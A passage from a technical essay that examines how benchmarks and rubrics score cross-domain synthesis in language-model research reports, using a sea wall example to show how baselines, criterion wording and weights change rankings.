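S₁ and S₂ are the scores on the separate parts, S_comp is the score on the combined question, and Δ is the gap. For the towns, Δ = 0.50 − 0.64 = −0.14.

The assumption of independent errors matters a great deal. A town with a complicated coastline might also have an unusual housing market, so a model that gets one part wrong would be more likely to get the other wrong too. The expected share with both parts right is then:

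P(both) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the chances of getting each part right, and r is the correlation between success on the two parts. If each chance is 80%, the chance of getting both parts right is 0.64 + 0.16r.

| How the errors are related | Both parts right | Left to explain if the combined score is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Never in the same town (r = −0.25) | 60% | 10 points |
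| Independent (r = 0) | 64% | 14 points |
| Partly in the same towns (r = 0.5) | 72% | 22 points |
| Always in the same towns (r = 1) | 80% | 30 points |

A combined score of 50% is below the expected score in every row, so the model must be failing at something beyond the two parts. A score of 66% would be harder to interpret, because it is above the 64% baseline but 6 points below the expected score if r is 0.5.

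It is better to count how often the model gets both parts of the same question right than to estimate r. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with questions that combine common sense and arithmetic. One question lists a power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, a leaf blower and seven screwdrivers, and asks how many items go into a cabinet for electrical equipment. The answer is five. The model also gets each part as a separate question. One asks which items are electrical, and the other names those items and asks how many there are.

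Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, got 81.1% on the first part and 83.9% on the second. It got both right for 68.3% of the questions, almost exactly the 68.0% expected if success on one part were independent of success on the other. On the combined questions it scored 33.3%, which is 35 points lower. The larger Llama 3.3 70B got both parts right for 90.0% of the questions but scored 73.3% on the combined ones, a gap of nearly 17 points. Human volunteers had no such gap, and the models had little or no gap on two older tests that combine steps of the same kind, either two facts or two calculations.

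This is the strongest evidence here that mixing kinds of reasoning can be difficult in itself, although common sense and arithmetic aren't academic disciplines and the models are old. The separate questions also provide hints. "Which items go into the cabinet?" shows that the items have to be sorted, which the model must work out for itself in the combined question. In a real problem, recognizing that a second field matters is part of synthesis, so it makes sense to count a failure to do so. But that failure needs a different remedy from a failure to connect two fields that the model has already considered.

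### Failures with nothing to integrate

Even a gap measured this way can have a simpler cause than a failure to integrate. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, put two unrelated mathematics problems into one prompt and required both answers to be correct. The task required no integration, yet the average success rate on the first attempt was 8.2% across eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. Both solutions had to fit within one length limit, so a long first solution could leave too little room for the second.

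A useful control for the sea wall question would ask for the flood estimate and the building forecast in one prompt, without asking the model to combine them. Suppose the model gets both numbers right for 70% of towns when the questions are in separate prompts and 62% when they share one, but gets the total cost right for only 50%. Then handling two tasks at once accounts for 8 points of the 20-point drop, which leaves 12 to explain. Some of those may be arithmetic errors, since the model also has to multiply and add to get the total.

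The number of attempts has to match as well. If the model gets two independent tries at each part and either may count, its success rate rises from 80% to 96% on each part and is about 92% on both. Two tries at the whole question, at 64% each, give only 87%, because a single try has to get both parts right. Liu and colleagues prove that this difference arises whenever the attempts and the parts are independent. An evaluator who overlooked it would wrongly attribute the 5-point gap to weak integration.

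Neither of the main benchmarks has a baseline of this kind. SEE doesn't test the parts of its questions separately. Gong and colleagues have the single-field questions, but they compare the combined score with the average score on those questions. If a model scored 80% on each of two parts and its errors were independent, it would get both right 64% of the time, so it would appear to lose 16 points even if it combined them perfectly. The published figures also suggest that many combined questions don't require correct answers to both of the originals. Recall was about 20% on each part, which gives a product of 4%, but recall on the combined questions was 16%. Recall gives partial credit, so the product is only a rough guide.

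### What checkable answers gain and lose

Checking a final answer is much easier than judging a report. When two different judges graded the same 1,111 SEE answers from one model, they agreed on all but one, with a kappa of 0.998. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, the two judges that applied rubrics to whole reports reached a kappa of only 0.53. A judge with a reference answer has little room to reward headings, length or confident phrasing. A model that answers only "$800,000" gets full marks, even though it shows no reasoning. Any one such answer could be luck, but luck is unlikely to explain a high score over hundreds of well-designed questions.

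A drawback of such tests is that every question needs an answer fixed in advance. Guo and colleagues left out proofs because they had no automatic way to check them, and turned the remaining questions into multiple choice. The town's real decision also involves how much its residents value staying where they are, and no reference answer can settle that. A good report might recommend the wall with a limit on new houses, an option the question writer never considered.

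Whoever writes the question also decides which fields matter. Including figures on building behind other flood walls strongly suggests that the answer should consider building. Gong and colleagues go further and list the relevant fields in each model's prompt. A town council would more likely ask only "What should we do about flooding?" Open research prompts leave the model to choose the fields, and Sharma and colleagues label their prompts by how many areas they span.

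A correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it, either. Han and colleagues acknowledge this, and Gong and colleagues tell models to leave out their reasoning. Whether the score measures integration (its construct validity) then depends entirely on the questions, because a model that finds a shortcut gets the same mark as one that combines the fields. So a high score doesn't guarantee a useful report, either. The council needs the reasons as well as the number, because it has to explain to 100 households why they should move.

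## Scoring integration in the text of an answer

To check the reasons in an answer, evaluators have to grade its prose, which they do in four main ways. They score the answer against criteria written for each prompt, rate a quality such as insight on one overall scale, compare the answer with a reference report, or count how many expected findings it contains. Many benchmarks combine these methods.

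The sea wall answers provide a quick check on all four. A measure of cross-domain synthesis should rank answer C above answer B because C combined two fields while B only discussed three separately, not just because B made a mistake about storms.

### Prompt-specific criteria

For ResearchRubrics (November 2025), Sharma and colleagues had people write all 2,593 criteria for 101 prompts. Building the benchmark took more than 2,800 hours of human work. The prompts cover subjects such as history, business planning, machine learning and consumer research, and each has 20 to 43 criteria.

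Three people worked on every prompt. One drafted it with its criteria, a second reviewed the draft and revised it with the first, and a third made the final changes. Sharma and colleagues call all three experts, by which they mean people with a strong background in science or engineering who are skilled at designing and evaluating tasks. The writers chose subjects they knew, but they didn't have to be specialists in them. A criterion can reward a connection between fields only if the writer has seen that connection. A generalist might well realise that a bus depot's charging capacity limits how many buses a city should buy, but is more likely to miss less obvious connections.

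The criteria fall into six groups, or axes: explicit requirements, implicit requirements, synthesis of information, use of references, communication quality and instruction following. The synthesis axis covers whether an answer connects information "across multiple sources or sub-parts of the query". In the accompanying example, the task is to summarize several studies on renewable energy adoption, and a good answer identifies overall trends. All of those studies could come from economics, so an answer can do well on this axis while drawing on only one field.

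Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5. Weights of 4 and 5 mark things an adequate answer must contain, and −4 and −5 mark errors bad enough to make an answer harmful or invalid. Criteria weighted from −3 to 3 are optional. On this scale, the synthesis criterion in the bus example would be optional because its weight is 3. But a purchasing plan that ignores the depot's capacity is hardly usable, so a weight of 4 or 5 would suit the criterion better.

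Sharma and colleagues also label every prompt for three kinds of difficulty. Logical nesting is the number of reasoning steps that depend on earlier ones, exploration is how much the prompt leaves open, and conceptual breadth is the number and variety of topics. Breadth has three levels:

| Breadth | Definition | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | One domain or topic, with one main source or framework | 36 |
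| Moderate | Two to five loosely connected subtopics or data sources | 52 |
| High | More than five sources, or clearly separate domains | 13 |

A question that needs six engineering studies counts as high breadth because of the "or" in the last row. But the example for moderate breadth needs two fields, since it applies a concept from physics to a medical device. The label therefore doesn't separate questions that need one field from those that need several.

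### Where the reports lost marks

Sharma and colleagues tested the 2025 versions of three deep-research systems. The judge could mark a criterion as met, partly met or not met, and a stricter version of the score counted "partly met" as not met.

| System | With partial credit | Without partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity | 56.6% | 48.7% |

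Implicit requirements and synthesis together made up 45–50% of failures. That sounds like strong evidence that the systems were bad at combining information, but the calculation behind it is unusual. For each prompt, Sharma and colleagues work out what share of the failed criteria belongs to an axis, and then average that share over the prompts that have any criteria on the axis:

F = average of (failed criteria on the axis ÷ all failed criteria)

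Suppose a report on one prompt fails eight criteria, two of them about synthesis, and a report on another prompt fails two, one of them about synthesis. The shares are 25% and 50%, so their average, F, is 37.5%, even though only three of the ten failures (30%) concern synthesis. The average also excludes prompts without a synthesis criterion. The shares for the six axes therefore need not add up to 100%, and adding two of them doesn't give an exact share of all failures.

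Implicit requirements are also one of the two largest axes, so they would produce many failures even if they were no harder than the rest. Elsewhere in the paper, Sharma and colleagues attribute the same 45–50% to implicit requirements alone. Both points make it hard to tell how much of the problem was synthesis. A more informative result is that most synthesis failures involved mandatory criteria, meaning connections that the rubric's writers considered essential, while most implicit failures involved optional ones.

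Scores fell steadily as prompts required longer chains of reasoning. They fell less steeply with breadth, so Sharma and colleagues conclude that the systems handle synthesis across domains better than long chains of inference. The evidence for this is thin, because there were only 13 high-breadth prompts and the breadth label mixes sources with fields. The score for a high-breadth prompt also includes citations, clarity and other criteria, so a report could score well and still fail every criterion that required a connection.

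Longer reports tended to score higher. For the Gemini and OpenAI systems, the correlation between length and score was about 0.24 to 0.28, so length accounts for at most 8% of the variation in either system's scores. The correlation was lower for Perplexity, whose reports averaged about 1,800 words, compared with 7,500 for Gemini and 6,300 for OpenAI. Sharma and colleagues think that longer reports score higher mostly because they contain more of what the criteria require. They acknowledge that the judges might also favour length itself, and that testing this would require varying length while keeping the information the same.

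### Short criteria and long ones

To check the judges, Sharma and colleagues compared the verdicts of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with those of nine human graders, who assessed the 303 reports on the same criteria. Macro F1 was between 0.72 and 0.76 with two possible verdicts, and between 0.53 and 0.57 with three. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity, but some of the drop comes from how agreement is counted. If a person chooses "partly met" and the judge chooses "not met", they disagree under the three-way scheme but agree under the two-way one.

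People and judges disagreed slightly more often per criterion on synthesis and references than on the other axes. This fits the idea that a connection is harder to verify than a fact.

Sharma and colleagues also tested two changes to the wording of criteria. The first added a few short examples in brackets, such as the name of a study or policy that would satisfy the criterion. They report that, with two possible verdicts, examples raised agreement by 3–4 points, but their published scores show smaller gains of 1.2, 2.7 and 2.8 points for the three systems. In the second, a language model rewrote each criterion as a single, more detailed sentence of about 100 words. They report that this cut agreement by 15–20 points, but the published scores show a drop of almost 22 in the worst case.

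The likely reason is that the rewritten criteria no longer tested quite the same thing. The model had instructions to keep the original content but also to add definitions, examples and any missing information. The criterion "Uses the depot's charging capacity to set the pace of purchases" is short and names the exact connection that matters. A longer version might also mention transformers, night-time electricity prices and the time needed for a new grid connection. A judge could then fail a report that used the depot's capacity correctly but left out the transformers, so the criterion would measure coverage instead of synthesis.

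### Overall ratings

Rating a whole report for depth or insight avoids the work of writing criteria, but the ratings can cluster near the top of the scale. In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a deep-research system called DualGraph on DeepResearchGym, a benchmark whose judge rates qualities including depth, breadth and insight. Using GPT-4.1, DualGraph averaged 99.99 for depth and 99.98 for breadth. When Shi and colleagues removed the part of the system that tracks how concepts are related, it still averaged 99.95 for both. Both versions scored so close to the maximum that these two ratings can't show whether tracking relations improves integration.

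A report can also get a high rating while missing most of the important material. *DRBench* (2025) tests agents that research a business question using both the web and a fictional company's emails, chats and files. The judge rates each report from 1 to 10 on six criteria, including depth of analysis and completeness, and averages the ratings. An agent running on GPT-4o got 88.2% for report quality, although its reports contained only 13.2% of the relevant findings the benchmark's designers had planted.

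In *YESciEval* (D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch, 2025), language models write short answers to scientific questions from the abstracts of relevant papers, and judges grade each answer on nine scales from 1 to 5. One scale, called "Integration", covers whether the answer joins its sources "using appropriate markers of provenance/quotation and logical connectors for each reference", and whether it does so in a single paragraph. A 5 requires a smooth narrative in one well-structured paragraph, while the description of a 2 mentions sporadic connectors and several paragraphs with no unifying structure.

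These are mostly features of the writing. If answer B's three paragraphs were merged into one, with a citation after each claim, it could fit the description of a 5 better than answer C, which needs a table. Boix Mansilla and colleagues placed student papers that used the language of integration mechanically at only the second of four levels, but here the same habit could help an answer reach the top of the scale.

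The current list, YESciEval's *Rubrics*, has grown to 22 scales. Its summary of integration still mentions connectors but has dropped the reference to a single paragraph. Five of the newer scales concern breadth. They reward coverage of several contexts, methods, dimensions, scopes or scales of analysis, so answer B would do well on some of them. Two of the depth scales come closer to synthesis, because they reward explaining how and why something happens and describing cause and effect. Answer C's point about new houses does both, but an answer that explained only how waves wear away a wall's foundations would also earn these marks.

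### A synthesis test with no rating for synthesis

In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) report results for what they call cross-domain synthesis. To give language models a better memory, they store each fact in a database as a "Knowledge Object", which consists of a subject, a relation, a value and a record of where the fact came from. A model can then look up the facts it needs instead of reading all of them every time.

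For the synthesis test, Zahn and Chana stored 90 facts from pharmacology, materials science and clinical trial design, and wrote 15 questions that draw on more than one of these fields. One is about how a compound's binding properties might inform the choice of material for its delivery vehicle. This is a good question for the purpose, since it takes both pharmacology and materials science to answer it. A single judge then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on three scales:

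| | Specificity | Groundedness | Actionability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the facts | 3.40 | 2.20 | 3.40 | 3.00 |
| Model with the database | 4.87 | 4.80 | 4.13 | 4.60 |

Groundedness, which rose most, from 2.2 to 4.8, measures whether a reader can trace the answer's claims to the source data. A model can hardly score well on it without that data. The compounds in the paper's pharmacology tests are invented, so the model cannot know how they bind without the source data. The rise therefore shows mainly that the model used the facts once it had them.

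None of the three ratings measures whether the answer combined the fields. For example, an answer might read, "Compound X binds tightly to its target. Polymer Y releases its contents over 30 days. Use polymer Y." If the database contains both facts, with their figures, the answer is specific and grounded, and its advice is easy to act on. It could get close to full marks even though the compound's binding has no influence on the choice of polymer.

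Zahn and Chana suggest that the database lets a model make connections across domains that it can't reliably make from its own knowledge. That may be true, but a fairer comparison would give the other model the same 90 facts in its prompt, where they would easily fit. The paper's summary table lists the 3.0 score under "In-Context", the heading for models that have the facts in their prompts, although this model's prompt contained none of them.

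Zahn and Chana made the fuller comparison in a different test, using 19 questions that each required two facts from a set of 500. The model answered none correctly without the facts, 31.6% with all 500 in its prompt, and 78.9% with the database. Testing the model with all the facts in its prompt separates the benefit of having them from the benefit of looking them up. The synthesis test would have needed a similar condition, and also a rating of whether each conclusion depended on more than one field.

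### Comparison with a reference report

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, found in early experiments that judges gave uniformly high scores to reports they saw on their own. They therefore have the judge score each report alongside a reference report. The benchmark has 100 tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English, and its scoring works as follows:

1. The judge sets weights for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, depending on the task. It does this several times, and the benchmark uses the average.
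2. For each of these four dimensions, the judge writes criteria for the task and gives them weights that add up to 1.
3. The judge scores both reports on every criterion.
4. A program combines the weighted scores into one total for each report and calculates the final score:

S = T / (T + R)

The score S is T/(T + R), where T is the report's total and R is the reference's total. If the report gets 6 and the reference gets 8, S is 6/14, or about 43%. A report that matches the reference's total gets 50%, and one with twice the reference's total gets only 67%.

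*O-Researcher* (2026), which uses this benchmark to test a new system, says the insight dimension covers analysis, novelty and depth "beyond simple information aggregation". This rules out a plain list of facts, but it doesn't require a second field. Answer A's calculation of how high the wall must be also goes beyond collecting information. For a question that spans several fields, the judge may choose to write a criterion about combining them, and that choice can differ from one task to the next.

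The reference reports came from Google's Gemini Deep Research in April 2025. If the reference only sets several fields side by side and the new report does the same, both will get similar marks for insight and the new report will score near 50%. A score of 50% therefore means the judge found a report about as good as Gemini's, however well or badly Gemini's combined its material. The judge was also a Gemini model, and it both wrote and applied the criteria. Sharma and colleagues worry that this is circular.

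In the original results, Gemini Deep Research had the highest insight score, 48.5, followed by OpenAI's system with 45.3. When Shi and colleagues graded reports from the commercial systems with a common judge, Gemini scored 53.2 for insight and DualGraph, running on GPT-5, scored 54.3. Removing DualGraph's record of how concepts are related lowered its insight score to 51.8. The same change had made almost no difference to the depth rating on DeepResearchGym, so comparing reports with a reference seems to distinguish them better. But the change lowered comprehensiveness by 2.1 points, almost as much as the 2.5-point drop in insight. Because DualGraph searches for missing material as well as missing connections, the effects of the two can't be separated using these scores.

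### Counting expected findings

*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) measures "knowledge synthesis" in two parts, organization and nugget coverage. The system writes the related-work section of a research paper from the paper's abstract, and the original set uses 63 computer science papers. For organization, a judge compares the system's section with the one the paper's authors wrote, seeing the two in both orders, and the score is the share of comparisons that the system wins. Nugget coverage is the share of essential facts, or "nuggets", in the authors' section that the system's section also contains.

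OpenAI's deep-research system won 85.7% of the comparisons for organization but included only 39.2% of the essential facts. Neither score requires an answer to draw conclusions from the facts in combination, so a well-organized section with one paragraph per earlier study could score well on both. The original papers also all come from computer science, which limits how much the task could show about combining fields.

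Patel and colleagues also gave one of their own systems the important papers that the human authors had cited, so it didn't have to find them. Its nugget coverage rose from 30.7% to 52.8%, but it still left out almost half of the essential facts. Patel and colleagues treat this as a weakness in synthesis. Choosing which facts to include is part of writing a good review, but it is a different skill from drawing a conclusion that depends on several of them.

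*DRBench* uses the word "insight" for something similar. Its 100 tasks contain 1,093 findings that a report should include, some from the web and some planted in company files. A judge divides the report into claims and compares each one with the task's findings. Insight recall is the share of those findings that the judge matches to a claim. To stop agents from copying everything into their reports, the judge considers at most five more claims than the task has findings.

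One of the findings is that 85% of a grocery chain's transactions were linked to loyalty accounts as of the second quarter of 2024. A report that gave the percentage without the date got no credit, so the check is precise, and an "insight" can be a single statistic. Another finding is that 45% of online customers had used personalised product recommendations, and that this raised the average order by 25%. A good analyst might combine the two and suggest making recommendations to loyalty members in the shops. If that suggestion isn't on the list, it gets no credit, because the judge ignores claims that match no finding, and it also takes up one of the five spare places.

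The questions in *DRBench* often require an answer to combine different kinds of material. One asks how the grocery chain could use a US food-safety regulation to improve customers' trust, which involves both the law and the company's own data. None of the agents found the regulation, because they searched for general food-safety advice instead. Insight recall detects this kind of failure well, because an answer can't combine material that it doesn't have. But an agent that found everything would have perfect recall even if it never used the law to interpret the data.

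In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) count relations instead of separate facts. For each task, they start from a Wikipedia article, follow links to other articles for up to three steps, and select ten main branches of the resulting tree. A language model then writes a research question for that material and one criterion for every link. A report meets a criterion if it covers the relationship between the two linked articles. The benchmark has 144 tasks and 44,102 criteria, or about 306 per task.

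Two scores come from the same verdicts. Breadth measures how well the report covers the ten branches, each of which counts equally. Depth measures how far it follows chains of links within them. The chains that a report develops best get the most weight, and a missing link in the middle of a chain reduces the credit for everything after it. The overall score for a task is the geometric mean of the two:

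S = √(B × D)

B is breadth and D is depth. A report that scores 20% for breadth and 80% for depth gets 40% overall, compared with 50% under an ordinary average, so strength in one can't easily make up for weakness in the other.

Claude Opus 5 came first of 16 systems in October 2026, with 57.0% overall, 53.1% for breadth and 61.9% for depth. Grok 4.5 was second with 51.0%. All 16 scored higher for depth than for breadth, but the formula for depth favours a report's best chains, so this doesn't prove that the systems research topics more deeply than broadly.

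A criterion that checks for a relationship between facts comes closer to measuring integration than one that checks for a single fact. For a question about flood defences, a report might get credit for explaining that a sea wall can worsen erosion on the neighbouring shore. But the report could state this and later recommend a wall without considering that shore. Human graders mostly agree with the judge's verdicts in *DRBench Pro*, but those verdicts cover only whether the relationship appears in the report.

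"Breadth" also means something different here than in ResearchRubrics, where it describes the question. Neither kind of breadth is a count of fields. Ten branches of a Wikipedia tree might cover ten academic subjects or ten kinds of sea wall.

### Joining sources and joining fields

Most of these measures reward an answer for bringing sources or facts together. Some can also reward joining fields, but only under certain conditions:

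| Measure | Does it reward joining sources? | Does it reward joining fields? |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis criteria (Sharma and colleagues) | Yes | If a criterion names the connection |
| Integration scale (D'Souza and colleagues) | Yes, especially in the wording | No |
| Specificity, groundedness and actionability (Zahn and Chana) | No, only for using them | No |
| Insight (Du and colleagues) | Usually | If the judge writes a criterion for it |
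| Knowledge synthesis (Patel and colleagues) | Only for arranging them well | No |
| Insight recall (*DRBench*) | Only if a listed finding combines them | Only if a listed finding combines them |
| Breadth and depth (Huang and colleagues) | No, only for stating relationships | If a link crosses fields, even when the conclusion ignores it |

The most promising approach is a criterion written for the specific prompt that names both the connection between domains and its effect on the conclusion. For the sea wall, it could read, "Adjusts the expected flood damage for new building behind the wall, and bases the recommendation on the result." Answer B fails this criterion, however smoothly its paragraphs connect. Answer C meets it, and so does an answer that recommends a wall with a limit of 150 houses behind it. The blunt reply that began "Buy the houses" would also pass, although it never names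 a discipline.

Such a criterion works only for connections that its writer has foreseen. An answer might combine engineering with insurance law to show that nobody will insure the houses behind the wall, which could matter more to the town than the cost of the damage. To credit this, the evaluator could add a broader criterion for any other connection between fields that changes the recommendation. The judge would then have to decide whether an unfamiliar connection was sound, and it might also credit the answer that compared a sea wall to a vaccine.

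## How the choice, wording and weight of criteria change the ranking

An evaluator who adds a synthesis criterion to a rubric has to decide how much it counts and what satisfies it, and those decisions can change which of two answers ranks higher.

Take a rubric for the sea wall question. Three accuracy criteria about the wall and the storms have a weight of 5 each. Three coverage criteria, one each for engineering, economics and ethics, have a weight of 2. One synthesis criterion has a weight of w. Answer A meets every accuracy criterion but covers only engineering. Answer B covers all three fields but loses an accuracy criterion for its mistake about storms. Answer C is accurate and covers two fields. If linking phrases satisfy the synthesis criterion, B and C both meet it:

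- A earns 15 + 2 = 17 points.
- B earns 10 + 6 + w = 16 + w points.
- C earns 15 + 4 + w = 19 + w points.

Each score is the total divided by the maximum, 21 + w. The fourth column shows B's score under a stricter criterion, which requires the conclusion to depend on the combination of fields.

| w | A | B, if linking phrases count | B, if the conclusion must depend on the combination | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
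| 0 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.94 |

B overtakes A once the weight w exceeds 1. Under the stricter criterion, B stays one point behind A at any weight. C always ranks first because it starts three points ahead and gains the synthesis points whenever B does.

### Which criteria go in

A rubric can favour one kind of writer before anyone sets a weight for synthesis. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) examines a 100-point rubric for Korean essays that gives 50 points to expression, including sentence errors, spelling and register. Model-written essays got full marks for register in 70 of 72 ratings. Organisation gets only 10 points, for complete paragraphs and cohesive sentences, neither of which requires one part of the argument to affect another. Language models rarely misspell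 words, so this rubric gives them an advantage over students that has little to do with reasoning.

Changing the criteria can also reverse a ranking. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), the first rubrics gave expert writing an average of 3.4 points and a model's writing 7.6. A language model then revised the instructions behind the rubrics several times to widen the experts' lead "for genuine-quality reasons". The experts' average rose to 5.0 and the model's fell to 2.7 on papers not used in the revisions. The reversal was the goal, so it doesn't prove that the final rubrics were right. As a side effect, they also rewarded sections that read like miniature papers.

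### When weights matter

When all criteria have equal weight, several minor ones can outweigh an essential one. *Not All Criteria Matter* gives the example of a question about the capital of France, where a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing beats the correct one. The paper's method has a language model compare the criteria two at a time, in both orders, and calculates the weights from those comparisons. With the same verdicts on each criterion, these weights picked the better of two responses more often than equal weights did on all six benchmarks, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. The gains are probably slightly overstated, because two of the method's settings were chosen separately for each benchmark. Asking a model to assign all the weights at once worked less well, and on two benchmarks it was slightly worse than equal weights.

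On other benchmarks, changing the weights hardly affects the results. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment banking tasks, tripled the weight of one category of criteria at a time and found that the ranking of models stayed fairly stable. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) tried four alternative weightings, which moved the average scores by less than 1.5 points and did not change the order of the three agents.

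These results are compatible with the sea wall example. If one system is better on every criterion, no choice of weights can rank it second. A and B change places because A is more accurate and B is broader. Such differences can cancel out over a whole benchmark, even if the weights decide the order on many single questions.

Unreliable judging is a reason to be cautious about weighting synthesis heavily. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) points out that judges apply subjective criteria less reliably than checkable ones such as length limits, although equal weights treat them alike. At w = 5, one wrong verdict on synthesis moves an answer's score by 5/26, or 0.19, compared with 0.08 for a coverage criterion. The evaluator could lower the weight, but the score would then depend more on whatever is easiest to check, so it is better to first make the criterion easier to judge.

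### Loose and strict wording

Judges respond to how strict a rubric is. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gave four models strict and lenient versions of a safety rubric. Between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts changed, depending on the model, and at least 99% of those changes were from unsafe to safe, as expected. Ambiguous cases changed more often than clear ones. A loosely worded synthesis criterion is therefore likely to give the most help to answers whose integration is doubtful, like B's.

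Scores can also shift even when the standard stays the same. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reordered and paraphrased rubrics without changing their meaning. Scores tended to shift more with methods that relied directly on the rubric's text than with one that first converted the rubric into a fixed specification and adjusted the scores afterwards.

Strict wording doesn't guarantee strict grading. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) collected 53,447 cases in which a judge gave credit that three stronger judges all refused. In 32.9% of them, the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. In another 21.1%, the judge checked only whether the answer was on the right topic.

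The sea wall criterion suggested earlier, "Adjusts the expected flood damage for new building behind the wall, and bases the recommendation on the result", is vulnerable to the first mistake, because a judge might credit an answer that makes the adjustment and then ignores it. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) tells its expert rubric writers to split criteria of this kind at the "and". But splitting a synthesis criterion can remove the link it was meant to test. An answer that adjusts the damage but bases its recommendation on the unadjusted cost could still meet both "adjusts the flood damage" and "bases the recommendation on cost".

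A single condition that includes the link avoids both problems: "Gives the flood risk to future houses behind the wall as a reason for its recommendation." Answer C still meets this condition and B still doesn't.

Some evaluators go further and require an answer to pass every check instead of adding up points. This can matter more than the wording of the checks. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), only 5.6% of correct outputs passed one rubric when every check was compulsory. Allowing one failed check raised that to 69.4%, with the same verdicts. Small errors add up under a compulsory rule. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct outputs, independently of one another, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of correct outputs will pass them all. A compulsory synthesis check would stop B, but it would also reject good answers when the judge missed a connection.

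### Paying twice for one feature

Suppose the evaluator replaces the single synthesis criterion with three, each with a weight of 2: "connects the disciplines", "shows how the fields inform one another" and "brings the perspectives together". Each looks as minor as a coverage criterion, but the same few linking phrases could satisfy all three. B would then earn 6 extra points for those phrases, more than an answer earns for getting a fact about storms right, and would score 22/27, or 0.81, against 0.63 for A.

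When criteria overlap, an answer can also lose points twice for the same mistake. If two of the three accuracy criteria covered the point about storms, B would lose 10 points instead of 5, and B would outrank A only if w exceeded 6. The Arabic benchmark's instructions therefore require each fact to appear in only one criterion.

An alternative is to keep overlapping criteria but reduce their weights. *Not All Criteria Matter* tested one method that reduces the weights of criteria whose verdicts tend to go together, and it was 0.9 to 2.7 points more accurate than equal weights. However, good answers may tend to meet both an accuracy criterion and a strict synthesis criterion, even though the two measure different things, so it is useful to read the criteria to check whether they overlap.

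### Missing penalties for forced connections

Most rubrics reward what an answer contains and rarely penalise what it should have left out. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 model-generated criteria for medical and science questions. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check whether claims are true or that forbid something carried only 8.6%. On HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%. The imbalance is understandable, because listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer can go wrong.

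A synthesis criterion usually adds to the larger group. At w = 5, B gains 5 points if a judge accepts its linking phrases, and it loses no points if those phrases don't connect anything. The evaluator could add a fault with a weight of −4: "Presents a link between fields that has no bearing on the recommendation." B would then have 10 + 6 + 5 − 4 = 17 points and tie with A. The answer that compared a sea wall to a vaccine would avoid this penalty because its recommendation does depend on the analogy, so false analogies need a separate penalty.

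Judges can also misapply penalties. If the land behind the wall is a nature reserve, a hasty judge could mistake a useful explanation of why nobody will build there for a forced connection.

### General principles or concrete items

Two methods for generating rubrics give opposite instructions about how specific a criterion should be. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model compare better and worse responses to a prompt and write two kinds of criteria. "Hard rules" come from explicit requirements in the prompt, such as a word limit. "Principles" describe general qualities, and the model must remove all topic-specific content from them. A principle that contains a name, a number or a historical fact is invalid.

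Under one of the resulting principles, a response should "integrate the cited evidence seamlessly into the argument". For the sea wall, a similar principle might be "combines insights from relevant fields into a coherent recommendation". A judge applying it could reward a connection nobody had foreseen, such as the one between engineering and insurance law. But the judge would have to decide what counts as combining, and could easily accept B's smooth transitions. A criterion about future houses behind the wall would be invalid because it names the topic.

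The judge in this method must also pick one objective "gatekeeper" criterion, such as a paragraph limit, to check first. Subjective qualities can't be gatekeepers, so a general synthesis principle is never chosen.

*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach. OpenAI's o3 is given a reference answer and writes 3 to 10 concrete criteria, with weights from 1 to 5. The instructions ban vague wording such as "uses proper reasoning" and "demonstrates understanding". A criterion might require an answer to show a particular substitution in an integral. In the sea wall example, an equivalent criterion would be "Calculates yearly flood damage for 300 houses, not 100", which B clearly fails.

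The drawback is that the reference answer then determines which connections count, so an answer that used insurance law might fail every synthesis item. Bi and colleagues partly allow for other routes by giving full marks to any response that meets all the factual criteria, even if it misses those about the reasoning. This makes sense for an integral. But if "recommends the buyout" were the only factual criterion for the sea wall, an answer that said only "Buy the houses" would get full marks without any synthesis.

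Both methods did well in their own tests. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the *OpenRubrics* data chose the better response 70.1% of the time on average, compared with 57.7% for the same base model without that training. Bi and colleagues' full method, which also had the model revise weak answers, improved average results on mathematics, physics and chemistry tests by 5.4% to 8.4% over rewarding only correct final answers. Neither set of tests measures synthesis separately. When several fields could inform a report in different ways, it seems best to combine the two approaches by using one general criterion alongside the concrete ones.

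### Who writes the rubric

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, asked a language model to write criteria in the roles of user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. The instructions for the user role stress solving the problem, while those for the educator stress evidence, clear communication and safety. One prompt was a request for the strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. A rubric written by one general evaluator gave 3 points for listing all the companies. The rubric pooled from the five roles gave 3 points for recognising that this was impractical and narrowing the scope, so the two rubrics favoured different answers.

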